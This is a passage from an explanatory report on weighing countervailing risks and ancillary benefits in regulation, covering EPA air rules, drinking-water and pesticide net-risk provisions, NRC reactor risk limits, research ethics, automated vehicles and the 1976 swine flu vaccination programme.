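A rough calculation suggests that both sides were partly right. If ozone fell by 10 parts per billion throughout the lowest kilometre of air, total ozone overhead would drop by about 0.3 percent and ultraviolet light would rise by a similar proportion, too little for anyone to notice on a sunny day. But Americans were developing about a million skin cancers a year, most of them of kinds that are rarely fatal, so a lasting rise of even half a percent in cases would mean 5,000 more a year. The true figure was probably lower, because the rule mainly reduced ozone on the smoggiest days and in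 the most polluted places. Even so, the public would have learned more from a published range than from the words "very small".

The same rule had a helpful side effect that no court told EPA to count. In its analysis, EPA listed switching from coal to natural gas as one way power plants might comply. Gas releases about 45 percent less carbon dioxide than coal for the same energy, but Rascoff and Revesz point out that EPA did not mention the climate benefit.

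The two effects are not perfectly symmetrical, because the loss of the ozone screen follows from removing ozone by any method, while the cut in carbon dioxide depends on how companies choose to comply. As Wiener had warned, gas pipelines also leak methane, another greenhouse gas, which offsets some of the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide.

Rascoff and Revesz propose that agencies study ancillary benefits alongside countervailing risks when they first write a rule, so that the benefits are already on record if someone sues. They call the standard a "mirror image" principle. An agency may ignore effects that are too remote or too costly to study, but it must apply the same cutoff to ancillary benefits as to countervailing risks.

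### Fine particles and the mercury rule

The ancillary benefit that most influences American air rules is a reduction in fine particles. These are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and long-running studies link them to deaths from heart and lung disease. Equipment that removes other pollutants from a smokestack often removes fine particles too, or the gases that form them.

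In 2011 EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would produce about $2 trillion in benefits in 2020, about 85 percent of it from fewer deaths caused by particles. That figure combines rules aimed at particles with rules aimed at other pollutants. Joseph Aldy and colleagues separated the two in a study of every major Clean Air Act rule from 1997 to 2019. For exactly half the rules, the quantified benefits exceeded the costs only because of ancillary benefits, which come from reducing pollutants the rule did not target. Reductions in fine particles were the most important ancillary benefit.

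The best-known example is the 2012 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. EPA expected it to cost $9.6 billion a year. The agency could put a dollar value on only one benefit of reducing mercury, higher IQs among children whose mothers ate freshwater fish, and it came to at most $6 million. But the equipment that controlled these pollutants would also reduce particles, preventing 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year, which raised the total benefit to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

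Under the first Trump administration, EPA reversed its finding that the rule was "appropriate and necessary", largely by setting the particle benefits aside. In the introduction to *Economics & Environmental Policy* (Livermore, Ceronsky and colleagues), the law professor Michael Livermore says this decision had no foundation in economic logic. The emission limits stayed in force, and the Biden administration restored the finding in 2023. In December 2020 EPA also ordered its analysts to list a statute's intended benefits separately from any others, but it withdrew the order five months later.

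Some objections to counting particle benefits are reasonable, but none justifies treating the lives saved as worth nothing. If another rule is going to remove the same particles anyway, that reduction belongs in the baseline, and counting it again inflates the benefit. If nearly all of a mercury rule's value comes from particles, the analysis should compare it with a rule aimed directly at particles, which might save the same lives more cheaply. And because scientists know less about the danger of particles in air that is already fairly clean, the analysis should use a wider range of estimates there.

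The second Trump administration went further. In November 2025 EPA asked a federal court to strike down the stricter limit on fine particles it had set in 2024, which put particles in dispute as a target risk too. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of particles and ozone in its analysis of a rule for new gas turbines. It said its earlier figures had given a false impression of precision, and that it would still estimate the tonnes of pollution.

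When a benefit has no dollar value, the total includes the cost of compliance but not the benefit. Cost forecasts are uncertain too, and the benefit of removing particles could be higher than EPA's old figures as easily as lower. A range would have expressed that uncertainty while keeping the benefit in the comparison.

### The same standard of evidence for both sides

The policy scholar Howard Margolis described a double standard that works in the other direction. He wrote in 1996 that regulators treat a target risk "as at least as bad as the most ephemeral evidence could support", but ignore a countervailing risk or count only the part that hard evidence can prove beyond dispute.

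Wiener uses this observation to criticise the "conservative" default assumptions that regulators adopt when they lack data. For example, a toxicologist who doesn't know whether people respond to a chemical like rats or like mice may assume they respond like the more sensitive species. Adam Finkel defended such assumptions, arguing that they make an agency less likely to underestimate a danger and so avoid needless risks to health. Wiener replies that if stricter control of one danger creates a larger one, exaggerating the first makes people less safe.

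Two hypothetical measures show how this happens. For each, analysts have an expected number of deaths and a cautiously high estimate.

| | Pesticide ban | Dust control |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented: expected (high) | 20 (200) | 30 (60) |
| Deaths caused: expected (high) | 30 (300) | 10 (100) |
| **Net lives saved, using:** | | |
| High estimate for target risk only | +170 | +50 |
| High estimates for both | −100 | −40 |
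| Expected numbers for both | −10 | +20 |

If the analyst is cautious only about the target risk, both measures appear to save lives, although the ban causes a net loss of ten. If the analyst is equally cautious about both risks, they correctly reject the ban but also reject the dust control, which saves 20 lives. This happens because researchers have studied the dust thoroughly, so its high estimate is only twice the expected number of deaths, while the side effect is poorly understood, so its high estimate is ten times the expected number. Equal caution therefore gives more weight to whichever danger people have studied less. Wiener considers equal caution some improvement on a double standard but prefers to avoid deliberate overestimates on either side.

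The expected number of deaths can differ from the most likely number. If a side effect has a 90 percent chance of killing nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, the most likely toll is zero but the expected toll is 100, so an analyst who reports only the most likely toll is not being neutral. Conservative assumptions can correct real gaps in the evidence, such as the absence of sick or elderly people from workplace studies. An analyst who makes such a correction should explain it and look for similar gaps on the other side of the tradeoff.

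The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, defends a strict standard of proof for side effects. Its *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Risk-Risk Analysis, and Other ‘Cost-Benefit Cousins’* says agencies should consider tradeoffs that are "empirically robust", but not let them become an all-purpose argument against rules. That is fair if the target risk has to meet the same standard. Otherwise, it is the double standard that Margolis described.

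### The cholera story and other false alarms

Defenders of a strict standard can point to a famous example that turned out to be doubtful. Cholera broke out in Peru in January 1991 and killed nearly 3,000 people there within a year. In November 1991, the journal *Nature* reported that officials had stopped chlorinating many of Lima's wells because American studies linked chlorine's by-products to cancer. Graham and Wiener cited the report in *Risk vs. Risk*, and Rascoff and Revesz repeated the citation while criticising the field for bias.

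Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant re-examined the story in 2005, using investigations in two Peruvian cities and interviews with researchers who had worked on the epidemic. They found no evidence that anyone had decided to stop chlorinating water because of the by-products. Outside Lima, few places had been chlorinating reliably. Sewage was leaking into water supplies, and treatment systems were inadequate. Officials did express concern about by-products, but in this account that concern distracted them from more important obstacles to chlorination.

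The tradeoff between microbes and disinfection by-products is still real. But the claim that fear of cancer led officials to stop disinfecting water, and so caused the epidemic, is weak. Any claim that officials acted because of a scientific warning needs its own evidence.

Tickner also worked with Steffen Foss Hansen on a broader review of alleged false alarms, cases in which regulators supposedly acted against a danger that was trivial or did not exist. They collected 88 examples from the literature and from interviews with experts. Only four proved to be false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, the maize disease southern corn leaf blight, and the 1976 swine flu scare. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

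Only four of the critics' 88 examples were confirmed as false alarms, but that doesn't mean only 5 percent of all alarms are false. The sample consists of cases that people chose to complain about, and the unresolved ones may yet prove to be false alarms. The count also doesn't measure how often regulators make bad tradeoffs. A regulator can be right about the target risk and still choose a remedy that does more harm, and Hansen and Tickner put such cases in a separate category. A false alarm can have a countervailing risk too. The swine flu programme prepared for a pandemic that never came, and its vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

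No one has drawn a random sample of safety measures and checked how many had serious side effects, good or bad. Wiener proposed something close to this in 1998, when he called for regular data on all the outcomes of risk regulation, like the data governments collect on the economy. Until such data exist, neither a vivid anecdote nor a debunked one is good evidence of how common these tradeoffs are.

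### How far to follow the effects

An analyst who counts effects on both sides will soon find more than anyone can study. Hofstetter, Bare and colleagues (2002), in *Tools for Comparative Analysis of Alternatives*, compare these effects to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. They list ten kinds, including accidents, risks to workers, changes in behaviour, depletion of natural resources, and changes in disposable income, which are the basis for the cost-per-life-saved cutoff. None of the analytical tools they reviewed was designed to cover all ten.

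Wiener points out that the effects of a rule may not weaken as they spread. In a complex system, a distant effect can be larger than the one the regulator intended, so an analyst can't stop after the second or third step and assume that the remaining effects are small.

Wiener's answer is to compare the harm that results from deciding without more analysis with the burden of doing that analysis, which includes money, time and the harm that continues meanwhile. The agency should keep studying until the burden of the next piece of work would outweigh the harm from the errors it is likely to prevent.

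Suppose a measure would save 50 lives a year, apart from one unstudied side effect. Analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that the side effect kills 10 people a year and a 20 percent chance that it kills 150. The expected toll is 8 + 30 = 38, so adopting the measure at once saves an expected 12 lives a year. A study would reveal the true toll. If it is 10, the agency goes ahead and saves 40 lives a year. If it is 150, the agency drops the measure and loses nothing. The value of the study is the expected result with it minus the expected result without it:

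(0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0) − 12 = 20 lives a year

If the measure has to wait a year for the study, the expected loss is 12 lives. Assuming nobody would otherwise discover the toll, the study makes up for that loss after the measure would have been in force for about seven months.

If the worst case were 40 deaths instead of 150, the measure would save lives either way. The study would then be worth nothing for this decision, however uncertain the toll, because information has value here only if it could change the choice.

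Delay harms people here, as it does in drug approval, because they go on breathing a pollutant while an agency studies it. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that every analysis takes staff away from other work at agencies that already enforce many of their laws poorly.

The calculation needed probabilities for an effect that nobody had yet studied. Wiener acknowledges the paradox that an agency must analyse an effect to estimate its size before it can know whether the effect is worth analysing. Deciding how long to deliberate also takes deliberation, and so on without end. There is no exact mathematical solution, so he looks to institutions for a practical one. Agencies could start with rough estimates, study only the effects that might matter, and then check how accurate the estimates were. Decisions with many side effects should go to bodies that can investigate them cheaply, which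 rules out most courts.

Discretion about where to stop also allows bias. When the total changes sign with each added effect, as the fuel-economy estimates did, an advocate can stop at whichever step gives the preferred answer. The mirror-image principle limits this bias if the agency decides how far to trace effects before it sees the totals, and traces harms and benefits equally far.

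## Net-risk tests already written into rules

An agency has less room to stop counting risks at a convenient point when a law or official guide specifies in advance which risks may offset each other. Several American rules do this, but they differ in which risks they count, what baseline they use, whether they cap the added risk, and who bears the burden of proof.

### Drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act normally requires EPA to set each contaminant's limit as close as feasible to the level at which it does no known harm. In 1996 Congress added an exception, section 1412(b)(5), which lets EPA set a different limit if the treatment needed to meet the usual limit would make drinking water more dangerous, either by adding other contaminants or by interfering with their removal. The new limit must "minimize the overall risk of adverse health effects".

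Suppose a city can use less chlorine to reduce by-products that may cause cancer. The strictest feasible limit on by-products would result in 2 deaths a year from cancer and 15 from microbes. A looser limit would result in 6 from cancer and 5 from microbes. EPA could choose the looser limit because 11 people would die each year instead of 17.

This provision applies Wiener's rule to drinking water, with the feasible limit as the baseline. The law needs no separate cap on the added risk, because the requirement to minimise total risk already rules out any increase that isn't outweighed by a reduction in other risks. But the provision counts only risks from contaminants in the water, so EPA can't use it to loosen a limit on the grounds that the treatment equipment injures workers or runs on electricity from coal.

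EPA must justify using the exception, and it may choose not to use it. EPA's *Addressing Risk-Balancing Considerations for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards* describes this kind of balancing as applicable only to the rules on microbes and disinfection by-products.

The Act has a broader offset for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Most of it seeps into houses from the ground, but some arrives in tap water and escapes into the air. A state may leave more radon in its water if it runs a programme to reduce radon in indoor air. EPA must approve the programme if its expected health benefits at least equal those of full compliance with the stricter water limit. If EPA doesn't decide within 180 days, the programme counts as approved. EPA must review approved programmes at least every five years.

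The offset exists because radon in indoor air causes far more deaths than radon in water. EPA has estimated about 21,000 deaths a year from indoor air and about 168 from water, so a 1 percent cut in the indoor deaths would save more people than removing radon from every tap. But the people saved may not be the ones with radon in their water, so the looser water limit also acts as a cap to protect people whose water contains the most radon. EPA proposed both limits in 1999 but did not finalise them.

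### Pesticide residues

From 1958 the Delaney Clause prohibited food additives that caused cancer, however small the risk, and it covered pesticides that became concentrated in processed food. Sunstein recounts that the EPA defended a small exception partly on net-risk grounds, arguing that the clause could exclude one pesticide while leaving more dangerous ones in use because they did not concentrate. A federal appeals court rejected the exception in 1992.

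Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in 1996. Section 408(b)(2) of the food law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, now requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a residue. Subparagraph (B) lets EPA keep a residue limit that doesn't meet this standard if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk than the residue poses. A fungicide might qualify if it prevents the mould that produces aflatoxin in peanuts.

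This exception covers only effects such as cancer, for which EPA can't identify a harmless dose. It caps the risk in any year at ten times what the ordinary standard would allow, and the risk over a lifetime at twice what that standard would allow. Suppose the ordinary standard allows a risk of 1 in a million over 70 years. Someone exposed at the yearly cap would reach the lifetime cap after 14 years, even with no earlier exposure.

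Congress used a net-risk test to decide when the exception applies, but limited the exception with added-risk caps that apply however much good the pesticide does. Under the same ordinary standard, a fungicide whose residue causes 3 cancers per million people over a lifetime would fail even if the fungicide prevents 50 cancers from aflatoxin, while one that causes 1.8 and prevents 1.9 would pass.

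EPA must still find a reasonable certainty of no harm to infants and children. It can use the exception to keep or modify an existing limit, but not to set a new one. After five years, EPA must determine whether anyone has shown that the justification still holds. If nobody has, it must modify or revoke the limit within 180 days.

The law also lets EPA keep the residue limit if losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt the domestic food supply. This justification isn't about health, so consumers could face the extra cancer risk without any offsetting health benefit.

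### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

When the United States began phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, Congress tried to prevent their replacement with other harmful substances. Under section 612 of the Clean Air Act (*Safe alternatives policy* in the U.S. Code), replacements should "reduce overall risks to human health and the environment" as far as practicable. EPA therefore considers a substitute's harms through air, water and other routes together, which its *Fact Sheet* calls a "cross-media analysis".

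The section also bans some substitutes, using a different baseline. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires EPA to prohibit a substitute that may do harm if it has identified a less risky alternative that is available or potentially available. Suppose an old refrigerant has a risk score of 100, substitute A scores 30 and substitute B scores 10. A removes most of the risk, but EPA must ban it because B is less risky. If B didn't exist, this ban would not apply to A even if A scored 95.

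Because each substitute is compared with the best alternative, a company cannot defend a poor one merely by showing that the original was worse. EPA must identify the better alternative, but anyone may petition it to add a substitute to the prohibited list.

The comparison of overall risk is harder to correct after companies have switched to a substitute. In 2015 EPA restricted some uses of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. EPA's *Final Rule* relied on the agency's duty to prohibit a substitute when others pose less overall risk. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that EPA could not use section 612 to make companies that used HFCs switch again, because they had already replaced the original chemical. Congress gave EPA separate power over HFCs in 2020.

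### How much risk a nuclear plant may add

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed test. An owner who wants to change how a plant works, for example by testing a pump less often, may need the NRC's permission. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (revised 2018), describes how to support the request with a numerical estimate of risk.

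A *probabilistic risk assessment* models the combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could cause an accident, and adds up their expected frequencies. The guide uses two results. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that badly damage the fuel. *Large early release frequency* counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action.

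The baseline is the plant as its owner has built and operated it, including earlier changes. The limits for core damage depend on both the size of the increase in risk and the plant's total risk.

| Change in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Decrease | Treats the numerical test as met |
| Increase below 1 | Considers the request without requiring a calculation of the total |
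| Increase of 1 to 10 | Considers the request only if the total is below 100 |
| Increase above 10 | Normally refuses to consider the request |

The limits for a large early release are ten times lower, and a request must meet both sets. If a plant's total core damage frequency seems to be well above 100, the NRC expects its owner to look for ways to reduce the risk, even when the proposed increase is below 1.

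In an invented example, the owners of two plants want to test their emergency diesel generators less often. Each offers to install an extra pump that would keep the reactor cool if the generators failed.

| Core damage accidents per million reactor-years | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing total | 40 | 120 |
| Less testing | +6 | +6 |
| Extra pump | −4 | −4 |
| Net change | +2 | +2 |
| New total | 42 | 122 |
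| Would the NRC consider it? | Yes | No |

The net change at either plant is two extra accidents per million years of operation. A pure net-risk test would treat the plants alike, but the NRC allows a smaller increase at the plant that is already more dangerous. If B's pump prevented 5.5 accidents per million years instead of 4, the net increase would be 0.5 and the NRC could consider the request. The owner might still have to explain why it wasn't lowering the plant's total accident risk.

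Besides staying within the limits, the change must comply with existing regulations or come with a request for an exemption. It must preserve safety margins and *defence in depth*, the use of several independent layers of protection so that one unforeseen failure doesn't cause a disaster. The owner must monitor the results and prove that its methods and data are good enough for the decision.

Under the guide, the benefit of a change should be in proportion to the added risk, but that benefit can be a saving in money or staff time. The guide therefore allows small increases in risk even when no reduction elsewhere offsets them. It also doesn't count the air pollution that a reactor prevents by replacing coal. In this report's terms, it is mainly an added-risk test that lets the owner offset increases in risk with reductions within the same plant.

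The NRC considered a more lenient system that could have removed safety measures not needed for basic protection if they did little to reduce risk or cost too much. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry.

### Bundling increases with decreases

The NRC calls a package like the generators and the pump a *combined change request*. The owner must estimate each change's effect and the uncertainty of that effect, then assess the package as a whole. The changes should normally be related, for instance by affecting the same system or the same sequence of failures. The NRC may accept unrelated changes, but the owner must explain how it modelled the relationships among them.

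A package that includes a risk increase must not raise the risk from any accident sequence that is already significant, turn a minor sequence into a significant one, or create a significant new one. These conditions can block a package that lowers total risk. For example, if one sequence contributes 15 of a plant's 40 expected accidents, the owner can't raise it to 18 in return for reducing several others by 5.

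The guide also forbids offsetting an increase in risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a reduction in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The two estimates may not be equally reliable, and a cautious overestimate of a risk also exaggerates the benefit of reducing it. Suppose analysts deliberately overestimate earthquake risk by a factor of five. An improvement that prevents 1 accident will then appear to prevent 5. If the owner pairs it with a change that causes 4, the package will appear to prevent 1 accident on balance but will actually cause 3.

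These restrictions give up some real reductions in risk to avoid counting false ones. They make more sense when the estimate of the offset is weak than when an owner can demonstrate the offset by testing the equipment.

### Small changes that add up

A limit on each change doesn't by itself limit the total increase. If the owner of Plant A made 40 separate changes, each adding 0.9 accidents per million reactor-years, every increase would count as very small. Together they would raise the plant's accident rate from 40 to 76 per million reactor-years.

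The guide tells the NRC and the owner to track the cumulative effect of changes, and the risk model should include all previous ones. As a request approaches the limits, the owner must report the combined effect of earlier changes, the trend in the plant's risk, and whether a smaller increase could achieve the same purpose. The guide does not separately cap the cumulative increase in risk, so the main numerical check is the plant's total risk.

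Monitoring can also reveal interactions missing from the model. The NRC's chief concern is that relaxing requirements for a large class of equipment could cause many similar parts to deteriorate together. Even if reducing maintenance on any one valve makes little difference, doing so for all of them might remove the backup that made each failure tolerable. The guide recommends introducing such changes slowly when the evidence is uncertain.

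In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. One of the NRC's resulting proposals, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would extend numerical risk limits to changes that owners make without asking the agency's permission. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, give the limits in a July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Each change would have to add less than 0.5 core damage accidents per million reactor-years and keep the total below 100. The limits for a large early release would again be ten times lower.

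The limit for each change is half the "very small" threshold in the 2018 guide, but Plant A could make about 120 changes just under it before its total reached 100. Because the NRC would not decide on each change, the cap on the total would be the main control on gradual increases in risk, and it depends on the owner's model being accurate and up to date. The committee supported the proposal overall but noted that it raises questions about the models' quality and uncertainty and the effect of updating them.

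Under the 2018 guide, the NRC already treats the numerical limits as approximate when it reviews a request, and may accept a good argument for exceeding them, but an owner approving its own change must treat them as firm.

In June 2026, the NRC also issued *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, which endorses, with clarifications, an industry method for evaluating changes to plants with a wider range of reactor designs.

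### Medical research

Research ethics committees face a bundling problem too. Suppose a trial offers patients a new drug that should prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 people compared with no treatment. The trial also requires a biopsy, done purely for research, that kills 1 in 1,000. The drug's benefit can't justify the biopsy's risk, even though the trial as a whole seems to save 4 lives per 1,000, because the patients could have the drug without the biopsy.

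*Component analysis*, developed by Charles Weijer and others, deals with this by judging treatments separately from procedures done only for research. The treatments must satisfy *clinical equipoise*, meaning that experts disagree about which is best. For the research procedures, investigators must minimise the risks and show that the expected knowledge justifies the remaining ones.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, argued in *Assessing research risks systematically* (2007) that the line between treatment and research is too unclear to use in assessing research risks. Under their "net risks test", a committee compares the risks and clinical benefits of each procedure with those of the participant's available alternatives. It then asks whether the remaining risks are excessive, individually or together, and whether the value of the research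 justifies them.

The baseline is the best care the participant could otherwise have had. In the example, suppose ordinary care outside the trial would prevent 6 deaths per 1,000. The new drug then has a net risk of 1 death per 1,000, even though it is better than no treatment, and the biopsy adds another.

Despite its name, this test counts the risks to participants separately from the lives saved among future patients. These benefits can justify a limited sacrifice by participants, but they don't cancel it. Keeping the two separate makes it clear that one group bears risks for another's benefit, which a net count of deaths would hide.

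The two approaches differ most clearly on trials that give some people a placebo for a mild condition, such as hay fever, when an effective treatment exists. Under strict clinical equipoise, such a trial is unacceptable because experts know the placebo is worse. Wendler and Miller could accept it if the discomfort was minor, the participants consented and the knowledge was valuable. Weijer and Paul Miller replied that the net risks test doesn't protect participants adequately or explain how a doctor could offer such a trial to a patient. Their objection is strongest for serious illnesses. For mild conditions, the stricter rule may block useful research while protecting participants from very little.

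### Automated vehicles

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister concluded that licensing an automated driving system is justifiable only if the system promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks". The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to introduce the system. The commission set no separate cap on new kinds of accident, so a system could be licensed even if it caused some crashes that no human driver would, provided it prevented enough others.

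The commission was stricter about choices within a crash. It allowed manufacturers to program vehicles to reduce the number of injuries in general, but it prohibited vehicles from choosing victims by age or other personal features. It also said that people who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. A reduction in total harm could therefore justify putting a system on the road, but it could not justify everything the system might do there.

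The best crash evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had about 80 percent fewer crashes involving any reported injury and 85 percent fewer involving a serious injury or death. Much of the crash data is public, so outsiders can check the company's figures.

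The evidence on deaths was much weaker. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so even at the average human rate, less than one death would be expected over the distance driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A regulator who waits for such proof leaves people exposed to the risks of human driving in the meantime.

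One company's good average safety record doesn't show that another company's vehicles are safe. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Automated vehicles could still be safer overall, but Cruise's failure gave regulators good reason to assess each system separately.

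It also matters which human drivers an automated car is compared with. About 30 percent of American road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. Because drunk drivers account for a small share of the miles, the death rate would be roughly 30 percent lower without those crashes. An automated car that was 20 percent safer than the average driver could then be more dangerous than a sober driver. It would save lives if it replaced drunk drivers but cause more deaths if it replaced sober taxi drivers.

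The average for human driving also includes older, less safe cars. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer claims than human-driven vehicles generally, and 90 percent fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment. Waymo's lead was so large that the choice of benchmark hardly mattered, but a system only slightly better than average might do worse than the recent models.

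Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding standard. Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must improve road safety. The first requirement keeps reckless drivers from lowering the bar for manufacturers. The second covers safety across the roads as a whole, which also depends on whether cheap driverless taxis draw passengers from trains or create new trips.

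### The baseline in regulatory guidance

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing major rules, gives American agencies general guidance on such comparisons. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version. That version defines the baseline as "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action".

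The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the rule, and it may differ from the present. Suppose factory pollution kills 100 people a year, but firms are already replacing old equipment and the toll will fall to 60 without a new rule. A rule that would lower it to 50 saves 10 lives a year, not the 50 suggested by comparing with today's toll. Analysts have to consider how markets will develop, what other regulations will do and how many firms will comply. A forecast for automated vehicles would have to allow for human drivers becoming safer as automatic brakes spread.

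When several forecasts are reasonable and the choice between them matters, agencies should report results for more than one. This is especially useful when the outcome depends on what others will do, as when an AI developer measures a model's risk against what its rivals may release. By comparing the results, the analyst can show which prediction about others' behavior the verdict depends on.

Circular A-4 also tells agencies to consider important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks, and to hold both to the same standards of evidence as direct effects. The budget office issued it under John Graham in 2003, a year after Rascoff and Revesz criticised the office for counting mainly the countervailing risks. But an agency can follow these instructions and still choose a rule that raises total risk, if its statute requires or permits that choice.

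### Proposals for a general duty

Sunstein wanted Congress to go further by amending the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. His amendment would require agencies to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that their regulations don't create countervailing risks greater than the regulated risk. He also proposed that courts let agencies minimise net risk unless Congress had clearly forbidden it, and that judges scrutinise decisions that ignored side effects more closely. A new congressional committee would look for statutes that increased total risk.

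He took a clean-fuels provision of the Clean Air Act as a modest model. Before EPA prohibits a fuel or additive, it must find that the ban won't lead people to use another whose emissions are at least as dangerous.

Graham and Wiener had also argued in *Risk vs. Risk* that government as a whole should aim to reduce overall risk. They proposed better information, broader legal authority and White House oversight to catch side effects that no single agency was responsible for.

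Read literally, Sunstein's wording compares the new danger with the whole of the old one, not with the part that the rule removes. If a hazard kills 1,000 people a year, a rule that saved 50 of them and killed 200 others would comply. Sunstein plainly intended a stricter test, since he also says that agencies should minimise net risks. But even a corrected version would require only Wiener's minimum, that a rule do more good than harm.

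The amendment also leaves out ancillary benefits, contrary to Rascoff and Revesz's mirror-image principle. An agency might have to abandon a rule whose harmful side effects outweighed its intended benefit, even if its other side effects saved many more lives.

Sunstein himself raised the objection that endless study of side effects could stop agencies from regulating. The words "to the extent feasible" are meant to prevent this, but opponents of a rule could sue over every study the agency considered infeasible. The duty would hinder agencies less if challengers first had to present credible evidence of a substantial side effect, as the Fifth Circuit required for asbestos substitutes.

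Sunstein recommends that agencies start with expert estimates, preferably of healthy years of life saved, and then give extra weight to involuntary or especially dreaded risks. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but it would make the duty harder to enforce because it gives a court no clear way to decide whether one risk is "greater" than another.

Divided authority may be the hardest problem. If stricter reactor rules lead utilities to burn more coal, the NRC can reduce total risk only by relaxing its own rules, because it has no power over coal plants. An agency responsible for both could make the coal plants cleaner and keep the reactors safe. A net-risk duty imposed on each agency separately would therefore tend to weaken protection against the target risk, even where controlling the countervailing risk would save more lives.

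## When one side of the ledger is a catastrophe

Most reactors will never have a severe accident, so the NRC can't use their own records to estimate how likely one is and relies on models instead. The same problem arises whenever someone weighs a rare disaster against small harms that happen every year.

Suppose a proposed factory would make a medicine that saves 20 lives a year but might release a toxic cloud.

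| Release | Deaths if it happens | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Large | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Worst | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |

The expected toll is 56 deaths a year, so the factory fails a net-risk test. Almost 90 percent of that toll comes from the worst release, which has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in a century. An analyst who left out the bottom row would count 6 deaths a year and approve the factory. A distribution like this, with unusually many extreme events, has a *fat tail*.

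The probability in the bottom row is a judgement, because experience can't settle it. If the true chance were 1 in 200,000, the expected toll would be 11 and the factory would pass, but a hundred safe years wouldn't show which figure was right. In *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein distinguishes risk, where regulators can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. He oversaw federal rules from 2009 to 2012 and found that the hardest problems seldom came up, and that the government usually had standard methods for handling them when they did.

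A count of expected deaths also gives a million deaths in one day the same weight as a million spread over centuries. But a disaster that kills a million people in a day could also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on, and some losses are permanent.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 450,000 Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity. President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country.

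Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. On 16 December, officials suspended the programme because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome more often than expected. The rate in *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* implies roughly 450 extra cases. More than 30 people with the syndrome died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*.

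*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision for a later health secretary. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but none of them argued for a number. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in his memo that there was a "strong possibility" of one. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". Mathews then told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

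Mathews reasoned that "unknown" meant more than zero, and that any chance above zero justified acting. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance justifies acting just as a 20 percent chance does. He also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have had a small figure in mind for each. If the chance of spread was 2 percent and the chance of such severity was also 2 percent, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

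Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the advisers' figures could justify vaccination. The 1968 pandemic was mild and, on one common estimate, killed 34,000 Americans, or 170 per million. At that rate, a pandemic would have killed about 7,700 of the 45 million people who were vaccinated, and a vaccine that worked two-thirds of the time would have saved about 5,000 of them. The side effect killed about 30 people, so vaccination would be expected to save more lives than it took if the probability of such a pandemic was above 30/5,000, or 0.6 percent. The advisers' lowest figure was well above that.

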